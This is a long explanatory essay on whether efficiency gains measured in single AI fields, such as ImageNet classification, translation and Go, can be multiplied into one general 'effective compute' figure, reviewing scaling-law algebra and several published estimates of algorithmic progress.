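# Do efficiency gains measured in one AI domain add up to general effective compute?

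## What effective compute is and why its generality is in question

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, multiplied by an efficiency factor. The factor is needed because better training methods can reach the same performance with fewer operations, so the raw count understates how much newer models have improved. Forecasters use effective compute to track AI progress, and some treat it as the main input that determines what AI systems can do. But researchers have mostly measured the efficiency factor in one field at a time, such as image recognition, translation or Go, and it is far from settled whether a factor from one of these fields holds for AI as a whole.

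### Training compute, scaling laws and efficiency

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the network does well on its examples. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by the AI company OpenAI. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The count normally covers only the final training run,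 not the experiments before it.

Compute matters because performance tracks it closely. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or capability to the compute, model size and data that went into training. For language models the curve for prediction error is close to a power law over several orders of magnitude:

error = k × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is training compute, and k and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by another 11 percent. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line.

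Algorithmic progress is any change in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given performance. Some authors, including one writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefer the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data. To measure this progress, researchers pick an older method (the reference algorithm) and calculate how many times more compute it needs to match the newer one. That ratio is the efficiency multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier formally as f(C), where the older method reaches some performance with compute C and the newer method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). It is a function of C because the multiplier may differ between small runs and large ones.

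One can also look at the same progress from the other side, as a rise in capability at a fixed compute budget, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. Only the first version yields a factor that one can multiply by a FLOP count. Effective compute is that product:

E = A × C

where A is the efficiency multiplier and C is physical training compute. Suppose an older method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 2.5 × 10²¹. Then A is 4. If a lab now spends 3 × 10²² FLOP on a run with the newer method, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model should perform about as well as one that the lab could have built with the older method and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In terms of the scaling law, the error becomes k × (A × C)⁻ᵇ, so the line keeps its slope and slides sideways by a factor of A. Note that nobody in this example measured anything at 10²³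 FLOP. The 4 comes from a comparison at 10²², and the formula carries it upward on the assumption that the old and new lines run parallel.

The multiplier also depends on the test used to compare the models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes effective compute as a relative metric for this reason. Its example is a model with four times the effective compute of GPT-4 as judged by test loss, which is the prediction error on text the model has not seen. If the same two models were judged by exam questions instead, A may be different. Unlike a FLOP count, which doesn't depend on what the model is for, a count of effective FLOP is defined only relative to an older method and a particular test.

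### The 7.5-million-fold calculation

An early calculation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) shows the difficulty most clearly. OpenAI, where both worked, had already reported in *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown then measured efficiency by counting the operations each newer network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the photographs. By 2018, ShuffleNet v2 reached that accuracy with one twenty-fifth of the compute AlexNet needed. A 25-fold gain in six years means that the multiplier doubled about every 16 months, which researchers call its doubling time.

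They then multiplied 300,000 by 25 and estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold in six years.

The case for multiplying is that developers could use more operations and each operation did more. OpenAI's summary of the result compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation. The comparison is a good one, but it also exposes a weakness, because statisticians build a price index from many goods and the factor of 25 was based on the equivalent of one.

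### Two factors from different fields

The 300,000-fold growth runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. OpenAI measured these runs in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 10²⁰ operations, and printed its working for many of them. Set beside AlexNet, the larger ones look like this (the AlphaGo Zero figure is the one that the 300,000 implies, and the last column is simple division):

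| Training run | Field | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.0058 | 1 |
| Xception | Images | 5 | about 860 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Images | 22 to 31 | about 3,800 to 5,300 |
| Neural Machine Translation | Language | 79 | about 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | about 1,700 | 300,000 |

OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, but the gaps between fields are much wider. Image classification accounts for roughly 900-fold growth, or 5,000-fold if we include Neural Architecture Search, which consisted of 12,800 small training runs in search of a good network design. The rest of the growth comes from translation and then Go.

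So the first factor came largely from language and games, and the second came entirely from photographs. If both factors are taken from image classification, their product is between about 20,000 and 130,000. The 7.5 million figure is more than fifty times the top of that range, and reaching it requires assuming that methods for playing Go improved by the same factor as methods for labelling ImageNet.

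It is unclear whether that assumption holds. Hernandez and Brown split the 25-fold gain into two parts. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and each pass took 5.5 times fewer operations. A Go program generates its own data by playing instead of passing through a fixed set of photographs. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of the preferred trend line partly because most of their compute went into simulated games. When included, the two programs "single-handedly warp the trend". A change that lets a network learn from fewer passes over ImageNet might well not reduce the number of games a Go program has to play.

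### What Hernandez and Brown claimed for the number

Hernandez and Brown anticipated much of this. They described the calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper, called the result "somewhat defensible", and attached conditions to it.

One condition limited the estimate to "capabilities of interest", by which they meant training runs close to the largest size seen in 2018. Their examples, as of 2020, were AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi), OpenAI Five (which plays the video game Dota 2) and language systems. Under this definition, the factor of 300,000 applies automatically, without any reasoning about distant domains. But the definition doesn't help justify the efficiency factor of 25, which came only from image classification, because none of the three examples is an image classifier.

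They defined effective compute by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they matched the capabilities of 2018, then comparing the compute this would take with the compute needed to train the 2018 models. Scaling up here means adding compute, parameters and enough data to avoid overfitting (where a network memorises its examples and does badly on new ones), along with some tuning, but nothing more clever. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because no one could observe it.

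The definition they settled on has a similar problem. It concerns how much more compute 2012 methods would need to reach a 2018 level of performance, but they measured how much less compute 2018 methods need to reach a 2012 level. The two ratios agree if the multiplier is the same for small runs and large ones, and the ImageNet experiment cannot show that it is.

Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was more likely too low than too high. They had seen a gain of about 60-fold in machine translation over three years, and fast improvement over short periods in Go and Dota. They also argued that their method misses the largest gains, which happen when a new system first makes a capability possible. For example, they said that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to the level of the first AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used, or more. This is a plausible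 guess, but no one has run the experiment.

In the podcast interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez called the 25 a floor. He was confident that the two trends multiply, but said it was "not clear how to multiply them". He said some old systems keep improving as they grow, while others "fall off a cliff" and would never reach the target with any realistic amount of compute. For the second kind, the efficiency multiplier is astronomical or undefined. Hernandez and Brown recommended looking at the whole scaling curve in such cases, which is sensible, but a curve doesn't provide a single number to multiply by 300,000.

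They wrote that algorithmic progress has a domain-specific component and that it was unclear how well the factor of 25 represented AI more broadly, but they judged this a smaller problem than the estimate's failure to count new capabilities. Every task they measured had attracted heavy investment and shown large improvements. They expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks of that sort and, with less confidence, across image recognition, language and games. Most of the techniques are not specific to images, but they acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on neglected tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning. They described how far the trends generalise as a "highly interesting open question".

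Later work has often treated this question as settled. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a single efficiency term for all of AI. It pools studies of images and language into one statement, that the compute needed for the same benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. The 16 is Hernandez and Brown's figure, and the 9 matches *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), so both ends of the range come from image classification. *GATE* does list treating algorithmic progress as one-dimensional among its limitations. For language models, the current guess in the Epoch AI essay is that the multiplier grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At rates like these, a forecast depends heavily on which field's multiplier it uses.

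### Four questions

The claim that efficiency gains add up to general effective compute involves four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

1. Does a gain act like more compute at all? The formula E = A × C treats a better method as interchangeable with a bigger budget. Sometimes it clearly isn't. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which makes an existing capability much cheaper to reproduce. But as the Epoch AI essay notes, it does not let them reach higher capabilities with the compute they already spend on their largest models.

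2. Is the gain the same size in every domain? Twenty-five-fold in six years for image classification and about 60-fold in three for translation are very different rates, and each comes from a particular pair of systems on a particular test.

3. Does a gain carry over to other domains, and does it compound with other gains? Two fields could improve at the same rate through unrelated tricks, in which case neither field's progress would help the other. Compounding is uncertain even within a field. Batch normalization, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut the compute for one image-classification target 14-fold, yet Hernandez and Brown warned that such gains may combine in a non-linear way that is hard to predict.

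4. How should one combine unequal gains into a single number? If the multiplier is 4 in one domain and 100 in another, the ordinary average is 52 and the geometric mean is 20. A forecaster who wants one figure for AI has to choose between them, and has to decide how much each domain counts.

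## When a better algorithm is equivalent to more compute

A better training method is exactly equivalent to a bigger compute budget if it needs the same fraction of the old method's compute at every level of performance. On logarithmic axes, the new scaling curve is the old one shifted sideways. Forecasters who use a single efficiency multiplier assume this. Simple algebra shows what the assumption requires, and experiments on language models suggest that it fails for at least one very important invention.

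### The algebra of a single multiplier

Suppose an old and a new method both follow a power law, with the same exponent b but different constants:

old error = k₀ × C⁻ᵇ

new error = k₁ × C⁻ᵇ

To find the multiplier, set the two errors equal and solve for the compute that the old method needs. The answer is the new method's compute times

A = (k₀ / k₁)^(1/b)

C cancels out, so the multiplier is the same for small and large runs. If b is 0.05, a method that lowers k by 6.7 percent has a multiplier of 4. The curve is so flat that small differences in error correspond to large differences in compute. So if researchers misjudge one method's error by 1 percent, their estimate of the multiplier will be off by about 22 percent.

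Now suppose the new method also changes the exponent, from b₀ to b₁. The multiplier becomes

A(C) = (k₀ / k₁)^(1/b₀) × C^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

where C is the compute that the new method uses. An increase in b from 0.05 to 0.06 puts a power of 0.2 on C, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6. A lab that spends ten times as many operations then gets about 16 times as much effective compute. An improvement of this kind is scale-dependent, and its multiplier means little unless one also states the amount of compute.

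If the old method's performance with compute C is f(C), the new method is equivalent to more compute when its performance is f(A × C) for some fixed A. The argument works for any increasing function f, not only power laws.

With several domains there is one more condition. Write performance in domain d as

P_d = f_d(A_d × C)

The curve f_d can differ between domains, but one number A can replace all the separate A_d only if f_d(A × C) equals f_d(A_d × C) in every domain. Wherever more compute still improves performance, that requires A = A_d. If two domains have multipliers of 4 and 100, using their geometric mean of 20 for both overstates effective compute by a factor of five in the first domain and understates it by a factor of five in the second. Some averages produce smaller errors than others, but none eliminates the error. On a test where models already score close to the maximum, the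 curve is flat and any value of A fits, so agreement on such a test is not evidence for a single multiplier.

### An experiment with LSTMs and transformers

Researchers can train the old and new methods at several sizes to check whether an improvement shifts a curve or tilts it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, does this for language models. It mainly compares LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, which process a whole passage at once and have largely replaced LSTMs since 2017.

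The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million, on the same web text. They trained each model on 40 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, separately for each design, because a badly tuned LSTM would make the transformer look better than it is. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest.

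The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the curves are not parallel. At the loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At the lower loss that a transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the factor was 26. (The compute levels come from the Epoch AI essay's reading of the result.)

The team also measured what individual changes contribute by swapping one component at a time for an older version in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They relied on other researchers' results for mixture of experts, which is hard to test at this size.

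| Change | What it does | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each main step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the size of each adjustment | 1.67 to 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Changes the function each unit applies | 1.17 |
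| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Simplifies the normalization step | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast the adjustments shrink | under 1.05 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | about 2 at most |

These gains are modest and barely change the scaling exponent. When the team reverted four of the components together to imitate a 2017 transformer, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, and the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient. Over the range from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, however, even that small difference would more than double the multiplier, which shows how sensitive these calculations are to the exponent.

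The team also examined another scale-dependent change, in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. A 2020 recipe, named after its lead author Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla recipe increases model size and data at about the same rate. The team used a published scaling law, rather than new training runs, to calculate the multiplier from switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla. It is about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and about 7 at 10²³. The gain shrinks before it grows, so scale dependence can be more complicated than a steeper slope.

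The team extends its results to a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it takes as the frontier in 2025, and estimates a total gain of 21,400-fold over an LSTM. This is the product of a factor of 846 from the move from LSTMs to transformers trained with the Kaplan recipe, nearly 10 from the Chinchilla recipe, and about 2.5 from everything else. The team credits the first two changes, which depend on scale, with 91 percent of the progress, measured as a share of the logarithm of the total gain. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives 6,930-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate from published models. The team suggests that better data and many small innovations might explain the remaining factor of three.

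### One invention, two reported gains

The two measured points can show what scale dependence would do to a comparison between domains. What follows is an illustration and not a measurement. From the first point to the second, the transformer's compute rises 30-fold and the multiplier rises about fourfold. If the trend continues as a straight line on logarithmic axes, the multiplier grows as roughly C^0.42:

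A(C) ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.42

This gives about 800 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 14,000 at 10²³.

Suppose transformers replaced LSTMs in two domains, and this formula holds exactly in both. Developers in one domain train with 10²⁰ FLOP, perhaps because they have less money or data, and developers in the other train with 10²³. The first group reports an 800-fold gain and the second a 14,000-fold gain. The gains differ only because the second group trains with more compute, but a forecaster who sees only the two reports would probably conclude that transformers suit the second domain much better.

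Real fields often differ in compute by more than this. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, and under the same formula that gap would make the reported gains differ by a factor of about 200. Equal multipliers can also mislead, because a better invention in one field may have been offset by smaller training runs.

The exact figures are uncertain. An appendix to the MIT paper gives 7.9 instead of 6.3 for the first comparison, apparently from a different round of fitting. Changing that number alone lowers the results to about 440 and 5,000.

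### How far the extrapolation can go

The Epoch AI essay takes the finding seriously but does not consider it a "slam-dunk". The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP (below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs), while the headline results concern models near 10²³. The essay calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". It adds that scale dependence may itself change with scale, so a gap that widens between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP could stop widening at larger scales.

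The objection applies even to the 26-fold figure, which relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve. To match a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM would need nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than any LSTM in the experiment received. The team fitted the curve only to points above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it is based on data spanning about one order of magnitude of compute.

A sensitivity analysis in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the same worry. It varies the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain by 2023 then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The central value in this appendix is 3,360-fold, about half the figure in the abstract. In every variant, most of the gain comes from the two scale-dependent changes.

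Tuning matters at least as much as curve-fitting. LSTM researchers used to rely on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not memorise a small dataset. The MIT team found that removing dropout cut their LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling would take roughly eight times the compute, which is more than the whole 6.3-fold gap at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The team acknowledges that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap or change its slope. Researchers who wanted to scale transformers have given them years of attention that LSTMs have not had.

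The MIT paper cites a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that transformers have a steeper curve than LSTMs. But other studies the MIT paper cites found little or no difference in exponents, including between two kinds of recurrent network and between pure transformers and a transformer–LSTM mixture. The transformer's advantage seems fairly likely to grow with scale in the range researchers have tested. Its size at 10²³ FLOP is much less certain, and no one is likely to train an LSTM large enough to measure it.

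### Smaller tests of individual changes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied scale dependence to ask whether language models would keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at low compute but brings large benefits at high compute.

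One set of experiments tested several changes on two small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. The multiplier is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

| Change | Their classification | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
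|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares some of this work between parts of the network, and sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens. Both made training less efficient in the smaller model and nearly broke even in the larger one. This is consistent with Sanderson and colleagues' framework, as they say, but neither change made training more efficient at either size, so whether they would help at larger scales is a guess.

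In the other rows, the changes classified as compute-independent lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would help very little in a large model, so they are not good examples of a constant multiplier either.

The published table is also inconsistent. It gives sparse attention a multiplier of 0.96 in the larger model, but a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model. Under the paper's definition, a method that beats the target loss within the same number of steps cannot have a multiplier below 1, so either the multiplier or one of the losses must be wrong. Multi-query attention has the same problem at that model size, though by a much smaller margin. With only two model sizes and short runs, I would treat these results as a hint about the direction of each effect, not as estimates of its size.

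The multiplier also excludes speedups that don't reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data in and out of memory, which cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Its multiplier is 1 because the number of operations didn't change, but a lab with a fixed number of chips and a deadline could still use it to train a better model.

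Sanderson and colleagues also estimated multipliers from published results. In English-to-French translation, a basic transformer matched the best earlier system with about 23 times less compute, and a larger transformer matched a more compute-intensive system with about 52 times less. The increase is consistent with a gain that depends on scale, but the second comparison is with an ensemble of several models, which is an inefficient way to reach a given score.

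### Growth that depends on the baseline

Scale dependence has an odd consequence for growth rates. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same design, a modern transformer with mixture of experts, with exponentially more compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines how fast the efficiency multiplier would grow.

Measured against an LSTM, the multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year, because each new model is larger than the last and the LSTM's disadvantage increases with size. An equally correct calculation for the same models, using an ordinary transformer without mixture of experts as the baseline, gives a multiplier of 2 every year, with no growth.

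The 63 percent is therefore a return on extra compute that shows up as algorithmic progress. A forecaster would be wrong to record it as a yearly trend in algorithms and assume that the trend would continue if compute stopped growing. The MIT team also makes the stronger point that even if the multiplier over a fixed old method were certain to keep growing, this would not guarantee any improvement over today's models.

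The zero deserves some caution because the team did not measure it, but assumed that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture of experts as compute-dependent and estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain for large models, although the upper figure comes from comparing two companies' models that differ in many other ways. If the gain rises with scale, growth against the ordinary transformer would be above zero, but the two baselines would still give different answers.

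The baseline also affects how much a unit of effective compute improves performance. On the MIT curves, ten times the compute removes about 14 percent of an LSTM's reducible loss and about 19 percent of a transformer's. A thousandfold increase in "LSTM-equivalent" compute is therefore a smaller improvement than a thousandfold increase in compute for a transformer. Using a transformer's scaling law to predict performance from a multiplier measured against LSTMs is an error.

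### Compute saved, extra compute needed and methods that never catch up

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute that newer methods save, although their definition is based on the extra compute that older methods would need to match them. People often use these two quantities interchangeably, as the blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out, but they can differ greatly when the methods' scaling curves are not parallel.

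The MIT curves provide an example, though 10²³ FLOP is again far outside the data. By my arithmetic, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP using about 650 times less compute, and an LSTM would need about 8,000 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP. Either number could be called "the gain from transformers at 10²³ FLOP". If the curves for image classification diverge in the same way, Hernandez and Brown's factor of 25 understates the gain as they defined it.

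The choice of target matters for the same reason. The blog post reproduces a result from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* in which the time for required compute to halve varies by about a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy. Fitting a statistical model to all accuracy levels at once avoids choosing a target, but needs a lot of data and assumes a particular shape for the scaling law.

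In the extreme case, the older method never reaches the target. Suppose its error levels off at a floor F:

old error = F + k × C⁻ᵇ

If the new method achieves an error below F, no value of C solves the equation, and the multiplier is infinite or undefined. The multiplier becomes useless well before that point, because with b at 0.05, halving the remaining distance to F takes about a million times more compute. So a model that performs slightly better than the old method's practical limit can have a multiplier of almost any size, and an ordinary average that includes it gives no information about the other domains.

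The LSTM comparison avoids the problem because the MIT team used the same floor of 1.9 for every design. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, all of them came out close to 1.9, which supports the choice within the range they tested. A shared floor also means that their LSTM always catches up eventually, even if that takes an absurd amount of compute.

When a modified model fails to reach the original model's final loss, Sanderson and colleagues take the best loss the weaker method achieved and compare how many steps each method needed to reach it. The result is always finite, but it covers only the range of performance that both methods can reach. If the older method is the one that falls short, the measure leaves out the newer method's gains beyond that range, which may be the main reason anyone adopted it.

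### What happens if compute stops growing

The distinction between shifting and tilting a curve matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms faster than anyone can build data centres. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple model of the problem in an appendix. The usual assumption is

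capability = A × T

where T is training compute. Doubling A is then as good as doubling T, without limit. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100 units, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 as A rises from 10 to 100. It then stays at T², or 10,000, until someone builds more computers, because there isn't enough compute to use better algorithms. Doubling T to 200 would raise the ceiling to 40,000.

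Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT results "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong, a much more confident claim than the Epoch AI essay makes. I think the essay is closer to the truth, because so much depends on one small-scale comparison. The min formula is a thought experiment that Cunningham and colleagues did not fit to data.

The usual model is convenient, however, and researchers still use it. If A and T matter only through their product, a 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth the same as a 1 percent increase in compute, so researchers can estimate the value of better algorithms from an ordinary scaling law. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their own main calculation, where they set scale dependence aside. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, and assume that algorithms improve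 by the same yearly factor for both. Fogelson and three of his co-authors also worked on the MIT study, which found that large models have gained much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, cheap models would probably catch up more slowly than the shared factor implies.

Cunningham and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to the pessimistic model. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing quickly, which made those methods worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed budget, as many academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If so, past gains would be a poor guide to what a compute-limited AI industry could achieve.

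Recent experience gives the reply some support. The Epoch AI essay, published in February 2026, reports that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent inventions don't explain this well, since their gains arrive when training runs get larger. The essay names better data as a more likely cause.

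## What has been measured in images, language and games

For images and language, researchers have estimated long-run rates of efficiency gain in two ways. They either track the compute needed to reach a fixed performance target, or fit a formula to many published results, assuming that efficiency grows at a steady yearly rate. For games, the figures in FLOP cover at most a year, and the longer records use units other than FLOP.

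### Images

Hernandez and Brown compared about fifteen image classifiers, most of which they retrained from public code. The compute a network needs to match AlexNet is the number of passes through the photographs, times the operations per photograph, times the number of photographs. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The photographs are the same, so the multiplier is

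(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The 25-fold gain in the 7.5-million-fold calculation comes from the same series, cut off in 2018. The 16-month doubling time comes from the slope of a trend line through the network that needed the least compute at each date. A newer network could need more compute than an older one. VGG-11, from 2014, is ultimately more accurate than AlexNet but needs 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

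Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend on their choice of target, so they repeated the comparison at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015. The compute for that target fell tenfold in four years, and they report a doubling time of 17 months. (Tenfold in four years actually works out at between 14 and 15 months, and 44-fold in the six years their table lists works out at 13. The two targets give similar rates either way.)

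Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula instead, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They built on a dataset of 124 published ImageNet models and used the results in the original papers, with no retraining. In their formula, accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. The logarithm of effective compute is, up to scale,

α + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

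The middle term is algorithmic progress, and its doubling time in years is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. The fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159 give about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to resampled versions of the dataset, and those fits give an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide because the dataset is small and quite different parameter values fit it about equally well. A similar term for data efficiency was close to zero, so nearly all the progress they detect in images comes from using compute more efficiently.

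### Language

The 61-fold gain in translation that Hernandez and Brown report comes from one pair of systems. They fixed the score of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, on a standard English-to-French test. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers, from 2017, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its whole run, and its developers said that it passed Seq2Seq's score about 20 percent of the way through:

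4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

That is a doubling time of six months. A second comparison, between the larger transformer and GNMT, a translation system from a year earlier, gives a factor of 9. Both comparisons end with the transformer, so they mostly measure the size of one jump. A series that ended just before the transformer, or started with it, could show a much slower rate.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, covered a longer period with many more systems. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Their performance measure is loss, and their formula is a scaling law with two terms:

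loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the actual amounts multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. Its doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

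"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Together, the ten best versions give a halving time of 7.8 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions that let the scaling exponents change over time predicted almost as well as the chosen one. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether progress improved efficiency by the same factor at every scale or changed how performance scales.

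Extending the result over 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that the MIT team later compared with its own estimate. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, since both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

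### Faster estimates for recent language models

Newer estimates are mostly higher. The highest widely discussed one is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the capability is achievable and can train on the first model's outputs.

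Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. On a weighted average of the lines, with weights Scher chose by judgement, it falls nearly 60-fold a year.

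The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute, but an order-of-magnitude efficiency gain was clearly not developed in that week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for heavy compute use, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

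Only three of the lines cover more than two years, and they show gains of 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year. All three start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because the dataset has no earlier, weaker models. This starting point is too expensive for the lowest targets, since a smaller model could have reached a score of 5. The line for a score of 20 avoids most of this problem, and its 9-fold gain is still high but well below the headline figure.

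Estimates could also be too high because newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and because reasoning models use far more compute while answering, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Scher's overall guess for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

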